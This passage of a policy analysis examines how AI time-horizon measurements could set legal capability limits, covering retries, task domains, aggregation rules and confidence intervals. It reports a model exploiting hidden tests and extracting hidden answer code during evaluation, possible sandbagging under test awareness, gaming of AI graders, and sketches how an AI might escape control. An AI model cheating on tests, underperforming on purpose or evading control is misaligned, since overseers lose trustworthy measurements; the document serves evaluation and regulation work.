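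An 80% horizon avoids most of these difficulties. For the strongest models, it can be easier to measure than the 50% horizon. Mythos's 80% horizon, for example, fell well inside the range of METR's tasks when its 50% horizon had reached the top of that range.

A high success rate would still be a poor choice for a limit on danger if the number of hours stayed the same. Ord (2025) calculated that the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does, assuming a constant hazard and a doubling time of seven months. At the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America reports, the delay would be about two years. During that time, a model could succeed at half the tasks of the forbidden length without breaking the limit.

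### Why a limit on danger may need a rate below 50%

An unreliable agent can be enough for someone who is able to try again. One reader who commented on Marcus's post described how developers already work: they run the agent, check the result, keep the successes and discard the rest. An attacker can do the same. If an agent has a chance *p* of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

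1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 10% and *k* = 10, the chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 65% of the time. A hundred attempts at a 1% chance each give 63%. A limit's author could therefore start with a success rate of one divided by the number of attempts an attacker can make. For ten attempts, the relevant horizon is the one at 10%. On the extrapolations above, Mythos's 10% horizon would be somewhere between 53 and 216 hours, compared with the 16 hours reported in the news.

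This calculation assumes that the attacker can tell whether an attempt has succeeded. Someone trying to break into a computer system knows at once, but someone who asks for the design of a new industrial process may have to build it to find out, and ten designs are of little use to a person who can afford to build only one. The calculation also assumes that a failure does not harm later attempts. If the first failure alerts the defenders and they close the weakness, later attempts are less likely to succeed or never happen. An AI system trying to escape its operators' control may be in that position, since they could shut it down after one failure.

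The assumption of independence is the weakest part, because an agent that fails at a task once will often fail at it every time. In the extreme case, an agent with a 10% success rate always succeeds at one task in ten and never at the other nine, so ten attempts at a randomly chosen task still give only a 10% chance of success.

Zhao's model can be used to estimate a case in between. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, and tasks vary in difficulty just enough to produce METR's curve for Mythos. An attacker who makes ten attempts at a task as long as the 10% horizon would then succeed at least once about 24% of the time. This is more than double the chance with one attempt, but much lower than the simple formula suggests. If the hazard rises within tasks, the chance is lower still.

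However, many attackers don't need to keep attempting the same task. A criminal who doesn't care which company they extort can send the agent against ten different ones. If the companies' systems differ enough, the attempts are close to independent and the 65% figure is about right. An attacker with only one target can recover some independence by changing the instructions, the scaffold or the model.

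So a limit meant to stop misuse should be based on a low success rate, even if evaluators keep measuring at 50% or 80%. Suppose the limit is meant to rule out agents with at least a 10% chance of succeeding at attacks that would take an expert 40 hours. With Mythos's slope, the corresponding 50% horizon is 3 hours on METR's curve, 7 hours on the Weibull curve and 12 hours with a constant hazard. To be cautious, whoever sets the limit would have to choose 3 hours, which would forbid many harmless models if one of the other curves is right.

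Evaluators could avoid much of this guesswork by measuring the effect of retries directly. METR could count a task as solved if any of an agent's six runs succeeds, and fit a second horizon to those results. This would not require assuming that runs are independent or relying on any theory of hazards, and the existing tasks would need no new runs. Evaluators would still need tasks long enough to measure the second horizon, and more than six runs per task if attackers could make more than six attempts.

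## Choosing the tasks: how horizons differ between kinds of work

A model has a different time horizon for each kind of work, so anyone setting a limit in hours has to specify the tasks as well as the success rate. In early 2025, the best agents had horizons of an hour or more in programming, but only a minute or two at simple jobs that require a mouse and a screen. An eight-hour limit can therefore be far stricter for one kind of work than for another.

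### Nine benchmarks on one scale

The main comparison is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which uses nine existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). METR chose benchmarks that had public scores for many models and at least a rough estimate of how long the tasks take people. It fitted the same kind of curve as for its own suite, but adjusted it for guessing. On multiple-choice questions with four answers, the curve falls towards 25% instead of zero, because a model that picks at random is right a quarter of the time.

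Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which is not enough to determine both the horizon and the curve's slope, *b*. For these benchmarks, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, roughly the average on its own suite. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person two minutes and a model succeeds at 90% of them. Its log-odds of success are ln 9, or 2.197, so its horizon is 2.197 / 0.6 = 3.66 doublings above two minutes, or about 25 minutes. If the true slope were 1.2, the horizon would be only 7 minutes. At a score of 55%, the slope makes little difference: the horizon is 2.5 minutes with a slope of 0.6 and 2.2 minutes with a slope of 1.2. The method works well only for horizons close to the length of the benchmark's tasks.

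Science questions, competition mathematics and programming formed a cluster, with horizons between 50 and 200 minutes or somewhat more. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web page were 40 to 100 times shorter. Most of these horizons doubled every two to six months, but the distance that Tesla's self-driving software covers before a driver takes over took about 20 months to double. (Tesla is a poor guide to the best machine driving, since METR thinks that its competitor Waymo is probably far ahead.)

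Many of the human completion times behind these results are rough. Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on the mathematics problems, and he based the times for one programming benchmark on how long similar problems had taken him when preparing for job interviews. Errors of a factor of two or three in such times would matter a great deal to a limit of eight hours, but they cannot explain a fifty-fold difference between programming and tasks done by clicking.

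A short horizon can also give a regulator false reassurance, because a developer may be able to remove its cause quickly. OSWorld, which introduced a computer-use benchmark, reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures examined, often after the agent had planned the right steps. A better tool for clicking could give such an agent a much longer horizon without any improvement in the model.

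The research organisation Epoch AI points out that AI systems could have a long horizon on some work, since they can quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. METR would not count this as a task of several days, because many people could split the reading. A model's horizon can therefore be minutes or days depending on how evaluators define a task.

The horizons for work outside these benchmarks are unknown. METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that the benchmarks leave out most of the skills they need. Marcus also objects that the benchmarks leave out skills, and doubts that Mythos could watch a new two-hour film and sensibly discuss the main points of its plot.

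### Where length does not predict difficulty

For some kinds of work, a time horizon has no useful meaning. METR found this with questions about videos, using each video's length as the task length. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos of under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these scores, METR estimates that the model would fall below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes. A 16-hour (960-minute) ceiling based on this measure would therefore have prohibited Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was already an old model in 2025.

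To check whether long videos merely contain more irrelevant footage, METR tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, whose makers had marked the segments needed for each answer. The length of those segments also made little or no difference to the model's success. METR's explanation is that a question about a long video doesn't necessarily require more steps than one about a short video. A person who can skip through the long video might not need much more time to answer either.

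Price is also a poor measure of difficulty. On a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 model did not correlate significantly with the job's price range. On this evidence, a legal ceiling of "$10,000 of work" would not separate stronger models from weaker ones.

METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if the slope was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. At a slope of 0.25, a task has to become 47 times longer before the success rate falls from 80% to 50%, compared with about five times longer at a slope of 0.6. Whoever writes a limit could apply the same test to each kind of work before setting its limit in hours, but would have to repeat the test for new models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, task length appeared to predict success quite well for the weaker GPT-4 Turbo but only weakly for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR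 suggests that the plain percentage score may be more informative in such cases, and a limit could use that instead.

### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks suit a limit in hours better because they usually have many steps that depend on each other. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI also rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks.

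One success on a 20-hour task does not establish a 20-hour horizon. But for a limit meant to prevent attacks, such a success may be more useful to know about than the horizon, because attackers can often retry. Evaluators could also test for it without measuring a general horizon, which METR had not published for several recent models, including GPT-5.5, as of May 2026. A rule could name a few simulated attacks and forbid any model that completes one of them, whatever its horizon.

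METR's general suite mixes cyber tasks with other work. According to the forum post *How to game the METR plot*, the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six that took more than two hours, most of which came from cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training the model in hacking, and concludes that a developer could raise its horizon by training on such contests.

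With a ceiling in place, a developer would want the opposite. It could leave hacking out of the training, or train the model to refuse such tasks, and report a shorter overall horizon for a model that is just as good at everything else. Less skill at hacking is good in itself, but it should not allow a developer to build a model that is dangerous in some other way. METR has since doubled the number of long tasks, which makes this harder, but a developer could still do it with any suite that combines several kinds of work in one number.

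### Tasks that call for judgment

Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that scores well. This works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. A suite of automatically scored tasks is therefore weighted towards the kinds of work at which models are likely to improve fastest.

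METR's update of November 2026 tried to correct for this. It asked models to design evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and to score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the models did worse than people. But METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

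These results are hard to convert into hours. To fit a horizon, an evaluator must mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and judges may disagree about whether a proposed evaluation is good enough. If they raised their standard slightly, a model that often passed could stop passing at all. A limit on this kind of work would need a fixed panel of judges and examples of work that just meets the standard.

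METR has tried another approach for open-ended work that a computer can score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the amount of money at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is the cheaper choice only below that amount.

METR used a public contest in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. From interviews with two contestants and an AI model's assessment of each step, METR estimated that a further 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of human work and costs about $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when checked, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The models' estimated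 expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, which would pay for 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour.

Unlike a pass mark, this measure gives credit for partial success. But it depends on prices, which is a drawback if it is used to set a ceiling. If the cost of running an agent halved, its expenditure horizon would rise even though its capabilities had not changed.

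### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

Most workplace tasks have no such scoring program, but OpenAI has published estimates of how well its agents do on tasks that its own researchers give them. In October 2026, the agents succeeded without help at 46% of tasks that would take a human two to four hours. They succeeded at 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but only 35% of attempts to launch one, though the two jobs might look similar to an outsider. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader groups of tasks from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

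We can draw METR's curve through OpenAI's two results by placing each at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The curve then has a slope of 0.46, a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes, and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% figure is an extrapolation well below the two ranges.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam also estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting the company's data upward, and 9 minutes for Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. He says benchmark-based estimates are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google, which implies benchmark-based horizons of nearly nine hours and about six hours.

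Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure because some failures may not reflect the agent's ability. Tasks are sometimes ambiguous or impossible, and the tools the agent depends on sometimes break. If 10% of the tasks were impossible, a recorded success rate of 46% would correspond to 51% of the possible tasks, and 35% would correspond to 39%. Fitting the curve to these corrected rates raises the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26, which is a large change but does little to close a gap of 33 to 1.

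The benchmark side of the comparison is also an estimate. Naam derives it from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that combines many benchmarks, using a rule of thumb that a five-point increase corresponds to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so the index would have to be wrong by about 25 points to explain all of it, unless the rule of thumb fails for the newest models.

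Differences in how people measure human time could explain much more of the gaps. On one small set of repairs, METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Naam mentions a difference of up to ten times and replies that his gaps are much larger. But the factors multiply, so if the companies' estimates refer to people who know the code, a factor of ten reduces the gaps from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. Naam's comparison would then show only that agents do somewhat worse at real work than benchmarks suggest.

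Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* notes OpenAI's warning that these choices may change as models improve. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and researchers give it equal numbers of each. Its overall success rate is 65%. The next model succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, so researchers trust it more and make four fifths of its tasks hard. Its overall success rate is only 59%, even though it is better at both kinds of task. Success rates at work can therefore understate progress. If researchers keep for themselves the tasks they expect an agent to get wrong, success rates can also overstate what agents could do across the whole job.

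How OpenAI judges success adds more uncertainty. According to its September report, an AI system classified the outcomes, and OpenAI left out the uncertain ones. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report involved at least one human intervention, so its success rates are not comparable with the unassisted ones in the November report. Using an AI judge could become a bigger problem. Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

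These figures are a valuable check on benchmarks but would make a poor legal limit, because the tasks are private, the company grades its own agents, and it could lower their success rate by giving them harder work.

### How realistic the tasks need to be

Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too unrealistic to support any conclusions about work. He relies largely on five differences from real work that METR itself lists. A program scores every task, agents do not have to deal with other agents, few tasks require them to use a scarce resource efficiently, single mistakes rarely have serious consequences, and the surroundings mostly stay the same unless the agent changes them. Lee similarly argues in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and people, that it may be unclear what needs doing, and that people may disagree afterwards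 about whether it was done well.

METR turned such differences into 16 features and gave each task of a minute or longer a "messiness" score. In the original study, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of these tasks. Witkin thinks this should have been METR's main result. It would have been a useful warning beside the chart, but success on a group of tasks also depends on their length, so readers cannot infer the horizon for messy work from the 30% figure alone.

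METR concedes much of the criticism. It says its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the whole result instead of scoring it with a program. A colleague may still send back a code change that passes every automatic test. METR replies that it never meant an eight-hour horizon to show that AI can take over a person's eight-hour working day.

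For a limit on dangerous capabilities, these differences matter when they also apply to the harmful task. Automatic scoring distorts little when the task is breaking into a network, because success is easy to define. But a company's defenders respond to an attack, and one mistake can set off an alarm. A task suite with neither feature could overstate what a model can do against a well-defended network, although it might be accurate for the many networks that nobody is watching. Evaluators can test this by running the same simulated attack with and without active defenders.

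Witkin also raises the possibility that models have memorised some answers. About 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions. Witkin could check 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original study. Of these, 11 had public solutions and another 10 used public tasks without published solutions. Memorisation would make a model look more capable than it is, so a ceiling would be stricter than intended, which is the cautious direction. But a developer whose model narrowly exceeded the limit could reasonably contest the result. Evaluators can avoid this dispute by using only private tasks, which already make up part of METR's suite.

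### One model under three rules

An invented model shows how much depends on the way a limit combines different kinds of work. It has four 50% horizons:

| Kind of work | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Repairing software | 40 hours |
| Breaking into networks | 12 hours |
| AI research | 3 hours |
| Office work on a screen | 30 minutes |

Suppose the authorities consider horizons dangerous from 16 hours for network attacks and from 8 hours for AI research, but do not object to any horizon for software repair or office work. The model should then be legal. Its successor has a horizon of 24 hours for network attacks and the same horizons as before for the other three kinds of work, so it should be illegal.

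| Rule | First model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Highest horizon at most 16 hours | Forbidden (40 hours) | Forbidden (40 hours) |
| Ordinary average at most 16 hours | Permitted (13.9 hours) | Forbidden (16.9 hours) |
| Geometric mean at most 16 hours | Permitted (5.2 hours) | Permitted (6.2 hours) |
| At most 16 hours for network attacks and 8 for AI research | Permitted | Permitted for research, forbidden for attacks |

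A limit on the highest horizon forbids the first model because it is good at repairing software. If the limit applied to every kind of work, it would forbid much more, plausibly including chess engines, which may have time horizons of years according to an observation by Tamay Besiroglu that METR cites. Raising the limit to 40 hours would allow the software repair but also 40-hour attacks. Limiting the highest horizon does have the advantage of covering dangers that nobody has thought to list.

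The ordinary average gives the right answer for both models, but partly by luck. If the successor had instead improved at software repair, from 40 hours to 60, its average would be 18.9 hours and the rule would forbid it, even though it would be no more dangerous. A developer could also exploit the rule by making the model worse at software repair. If that horizon were halved to 20 hours, the rule would allow a horizon of up to 40 hours for network attacks.

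The geometric mean is the natural average for a measure that rises by doublings, but it works even worse here. With the other three horizons unchanged, the horizon for network attacks could reach 1,092 hours, or about 27 working weeks, before the mean exceeded 16 hours. If the office horizon were halved to 15 minutes, the network-attack horizon could reach twice that length. METR's overall horizon also combines different kinds of work in one number, though not exactly as a geometric mean, so weakness in one kind of work can obscure strength in another.

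Separate limits are the best of these rules, because they restrict dangerous work without restricting the rest. They take more work to apply, since evaluators need enough long tasks, with measured human completion times, for every kind of work covered. They also require a decision about where one kind of work ends and another begins. An agent has to find a security flaw before it can repair it, and an attacker needs the same skill. If a model can do software repair tasks that take people 40 hours, but only network attacks that take them 12, evaluators should suspect that they have not brought out its full ability at attacks. A strict limit on attacks may also restrict some kinds of repair.

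Some harms also need several skills at once. An AI system that tried to keep itself running outside its developer's control might have to break into computers, obtain money and deceive people, and a short horizon in any one of these could stop it. Regulators should still make each limit strict enough to work on its own, because a human accomplice could supply the missing skill and training could improve it in the next model.

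Separate limits still miss any danger that is not on the list. The remedy is to add a much looser limit on the overall horizon and treat a breach as a reason for further tests, not as proof that the model is dangerous. In the example, a developer whose model reached an overall horizon of 80 hours could be required to have it tested on kinds of work not on the list. A chess engine would not trigger this requirement, because the suite does not test chess.

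## Deciding whether a model is over the limit

Suppose a law forbids any agent with a 50% horizon above 20 hours on a named suite of software tasks, and a developer submits a new model for testing. The evaluators will report an estimate with a range around it, so the law has to specify which part of the range to compare with the limit. The range also leaves out several kinds of error, and some of these are as large as the errors it covers.

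### From access to an interval

Evaluators first need access to the model. An unreleased model may behave in unfamiliar ways, so METR has to set up access controls and fix technical problems before it can start. For METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without some of its safeguards), the model's raw chain of thought, and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold (METR, 2026).

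METR then chooses a scaffold, either a general one such as ReAct or a company's product such as Codex or Claude Code. It runs the model six times on each of 228 tasks, for a total of 1,368 runs. These should take about a day, but the software often breaks or a task turns out to need repair, so METR has to restart some of them.

After the runs, language models and keyword searches flag possible cheating. Several people read the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. They also check whether the agent had enough tokens, since an agent that runs out may fail at a task it could have done. METR has a result only once these checks are done, usually after at least a week or two.

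METR calculates the interval by bootstrapping. It draws random samples from its results, allowing repeats, fits a new curve to each sample, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. This range shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks were in the suite and on chance variation between runs. It doesn't account for mistakes in the times recorded for humans, disputes about cheating, or the possibility that the model could have done better.

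Some cases are still easy to decide. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes, and used the result to support its judgment that the model was a low-risk step beyond its predecessors. The top of that interval is less than six hours, so the model would clearly be under a 20-hour limit.

### Too few long tasks

To locate a horizon, an evaluator needs tasks that the agent usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its abilities ended. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She says she does not take the specific number literally.

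Near the top of METR's task suite, a single task can change whether a model is over the limit. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved an earlier estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20. Mythos Preview, the next model to reach the top of the suite, had an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In response, METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours, so a 20-hour limit on that suite would have been unenforceable from the start.

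Adding long tasks brings the upper bound on a model's time horizon closer to the central estimate. When METR roughly doubled the number of long tasks in January 2026, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The tasks added in November 2026, which Newsroom America describes as far longer than the earlier ones, should have the same effect. An agent with a horizon of 20 or 30 hours can now fail at tasks well above its level, and those failures limit how high the estimate can go.

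However, the same report says that METR *estimated* how long people would need for these tasks. Lee points out that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to attempt one. The new tasks therefore reduce the error from having too few long tasks but make the result depend more on estimated times. The interval for Mythos Preview comes from the older suite, so a regulator who wanted a verdict on that model should ask for a new test.

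### Runs in which the agent cheats

METR counts a run as cheating if the agent improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden method. GPT-5.6 Sol did both. On one task, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests, and on another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the ReAct scaffold.

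METR calculated Sol's horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Central estimate against a 20-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Under |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Over |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported | Over |

The standard treatment counts runs in which the agent cheated as failures, which understates its ability if it could also have done the task honestly, while counting them as successes overstates its ability if it couldn't. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

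The scoring of a few runs can change the measured horizon a lot. The invented agent in the earlier worked example had a horizon of 81 minutes and failed all six runs of its longest task, which takes a person about 17 hours. If it had cheated in three of those runs and they were counted as successes, its horizon would rise to about three and a half hours, even though the other 27 results stayed the same.

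METR considered none of its three figures for Sol robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. That is reasonable for an adviser, but a regulator could hardly ban or approve a model based on scores its developer supplied. A better remedy is to fix the exploited tasks and run them again. Until then, the regulator could accept a verdict only if the model is on the same side of the limit whether the cheating counts as success or failure, and Sol fails that condition.

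Evaluators should also record how the agent cheated. An agent that extracts hidden source code from a test environment has shown a skill that an intruder would use, even if it learned nothing about its assigned task. If the law has a separate limit for network attacks, evaluators should then test that ability more closely. The wording of prompts and task instructions has to be the same for every model, since METR believes it can influence how often agents cheat.

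### Errors in the human times and the analysis

Random errors in the human times affect the estimate fairly little, because a slow tester on one task partly offsets a fast tester on another. ErnestScribbler found that including this uncertainty widens METR's intervals by 14%. A systematic error affects the estimate much more. ErnestScribbler calculated a factor of 2.3 for such an error, which would turn an estimate of 16 hours into anything from 7 to 37 hours. Running the agent more often would not reduce the error.

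In the same reanalysis, doubling times change by less than 10% in every variation. A consistent timing error changes every model's horizon by the same factor, so the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. A lawmaker could therefore name a reference model and forbid any agent with more than, say, twice its horizon on the same suite. This limit would be harder to interpret in hours, and it would still be wrong if the timing error were larger for long tasks than for short ones, which is possible if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers.

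A change to the formula can also change the verdict without anyone running the model again. METR corrected its regularisation mistake in March 2026, which is probably why the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. A 20% correction would lower an estimate of 22 hours to 17.6 hours, making a previously illegal model legal.

A limit on the 80% horizon is particularly sensitive to the choice of formula. METR warns that because two numbers determine its whole curve, an agent that improves on very long tasks can get a lower 80% horizon. If the invented agent's three extra successes on the 17-hour task had been genuine, its 50% horizon would still have risen from 81 minutes to three and a half hours, but its 80% horizon would have fallen from about 30 minutes to 23. The extra successes flatten the curve, which then predicts more failures on short tasks. A developer could therefore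 bring a model under an 80% limit by improving its performance on very long tasks.

In March 2026, METR's Alexander Barry examined such modelling choices, including giving all models the same slope. A shared slope largely removes this problem because one agent's results can no longer flatten its own curve. Nguyen and Fithian found that it predicts unseen results better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 scoring measures. But it also makes every model's 80% horizon the same fraction of its 50% horizon, which hides real differences in reliability. The forum post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* contends that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. A limit on the 50% horizon is safer in this respect, but whichever horizon the law uses, it should fix the formula before anyone tests a model.

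### How much the agent may spend

A time horizon also depends on how much evaluators let the agent spend. METR (2026), in the note that introduced the expenditure horizon, acknowledges that the time-horizon method does not fully specify a budget for tokens, computing or calendar time. This matters mainly if the agent is still improving when its spending approaches what it would have cost to pay a person to do the task.

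Some recent agents keep improving as they spend more. In METR's five-day runs on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained roughly the same amount from each doubling of spending, into the thousands of dollars. The agents often declared themselves finished before they had tried very hard, so METR's software had to prompt them to continue. An evaluator who ended the runs at that point would have underestimated what the agents could do.

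Giving models more time can also change which one looks stronger, so a regulator who stops a test early may rank them in the wrong order. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives results for 18 models on a related contest, in which a lower score is better. After 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro led Kimi K3 by 3,100 to 3,125. After about three and a half days, Kimi K3 had reached 2,930 and was ahead of Sol Pro, which had improved only to 3,058.

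The expenditure horizon is the amount of money at which an agent's curve of progress against spending crosses the curve for people. Spending includes experiments as well as tokens, and experiments made up about 70 to 90% of the agents' costs on the speedrun.

The dollar horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. METR's main assumption, that people spend $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, gives Opus 4.8 a horizon of $3,300. At $1,000 the horizon would be $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400. Reducing the assumed cost by a factor of 2.5 therefore reduces the horizon by a factor of about 27. A consistent error in human times changes a time horizon only in proportion, so the time horizon is the better measure for a legal limit.

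If the limit were near human level, a regulator using the expenditure horizon would also lose the measure just as agents reached the limit. The horizon is defined only if the two curves cross, and they cross only if the benefits of extra spending run out faster for agents than for people. METR expects that this will eventually stop being true.

The curves of progress against spending are still useful for choosing a test budget. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for human researchers, 20 hours of work cost $3,000. A regulator could allow an agent that much for each attempt at a 20-hour task. Six attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost at most $540,000, which is affordable for a company that trains frontier models. The evaluators should also calculate the horizon at a half and a quarter of the budget. If the horizon is still rising at the full budget, the final figure understates the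 agent's ability, and an attacker with more money could use the ability that the test missed.

### When a low score is worth money

Today developers want their models to do well on METR's tests. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time-horizon scores. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to give the evaluators a good scaffold and tell them how to use the model. Under a capability limit, they would gain from withholding that help.

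The model might also deliberately underperform on tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz discusses OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. Some of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on biological tasks fell slightly, and he fears this may be sandbagging. A small fall is weak evidence of that, since scores also vary by chance.

An agent that completes a task without cheating has shown that it can do the task, but one that fails may still be able to do it. If evaluators have checked for cheating, a high score is therefore stronger evidence that a model is over the limit than a low score is that it is under. The statistical interval treats successes and failures alike, so a regulator has to allow for this difference separately. To check whether a low score understates what the model can do, evaluators should be able to build their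 own scaffold, train the model further on similar tasks and compare its score with its performance elsewhere.

They also need the right to publish what they find. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, which it understood to be a check for confidential information. But it also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that were based on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the test as robust formal oversight.

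### One interval, three verdicts

The interval for Mythos Preview's time horizon is 8.5 to 55 hours, so whether the model is over a 20-hour limit can depend on whether the law refers to the central estimate, the lower bound or the upper bound.

METR reported the central estimate only as at least 16 hours. If the regulator takes 16 hours as the estimate, the model is under the 20-hour limit and legal. But the geometric midpoint of the interval is the square root of 8.5 × 55, or 21.6 hours, and a regulator who uses that figure must forbid the model. If the errors are symmetric on a logarithmic scale and there is no other evidence about the model, the chance that its true horizon exceeds 20 hours is about 56%.

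A lower-bound rule forbids a model only if its whole interval is above the limit. This rule permits Mythos Preview because the low end of its interval, 8.5, is below the limit of 20. An upper-bound rule permits a model only if its whole interval is below the limit. This rule forbids Mythos Preview because the high end of its interval, 55, is above 20.

The width of the interval determines how far each rule moves the effective limit. Each end of the Mythos interval is a factor of 2.54 from the midpoint. With intervals that wide, a lower-bound rule forbids a model only when its central estimate exceeds 51 hours, while an upper-bound rule forbids a model when its central estimate exceeds about 8 hours. The table shows how often each rule would forbid a model whose true horizon is half or twice the limit.

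| Rule | True horizon 10 hours | True horizon 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid if the central estimate is above 20 hours | 7% | 93% |
| Forbid if the lower bound is above 20 hours | Under 0.1% | 31% |
| Forbid if the upper bound is above 20 hours | 69% | Over 99.9% |

The lower-bound rule would allow more than two thirds of models at twice the limit. A developer would also benefit from an imprecise test, because a wider interval has a lower bottom end. Both effects make the rule bad at preventing serious harm, though courts may find it familiar because it puts the burden of proof on the state.

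An upper-bound rule gives the developer a reason to pay for a better test. Four times as many independent tasks of suitable length would halve the width of the interval, measured in doublings, and reduce the ratio of the upper bound to the central estimate from 2.54 to about 1.6. A model with a central estimate of 12 hours would then have an upper bound of 19 hours instead of 30, which would bring it under the 20-hour limit and make it legal. The rule also puts Sol over the limit whether METR counts its cheating as failure or discards those runs, because the upper bound is above 20 hours in both cases.

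However, the rule also forbids many harmless models. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. A regulator who wants to minimise expected harm should forbid a model when the chance that it is over the limit, multiplied by the harm of wrongly permitting it, exceeds the chance that it is under the limit, multiplied by the harm of wrongly forbidding it. There is a 2.5% chance that the true horizon is above the upper end of a 95% interval, so using the upper end as the cut-off makes sense if wrongly permitting a model is 39 times (0.975 / 0.025) as bad as wrongly forbidding one.

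For a model that might escape human control, a ratio of 39 seems low, and the upper-bound rule is the right choice. For a limit meant to prevent less serious harm, a ratio of 9 might be more reasonable, which means forbidding a model once the chance that it is over the limit reaches 10%. With an interval as wide as that for Mythos Preview, the chance reaches 10% at a central estimate of about 11 hours. In either case, the regulator must check whether the 20-hour limit already includes a margin for measurement error. If it does, applying the upper bound as well would count the same error twice.

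## How fast horizons grow and how much warning a limit gives

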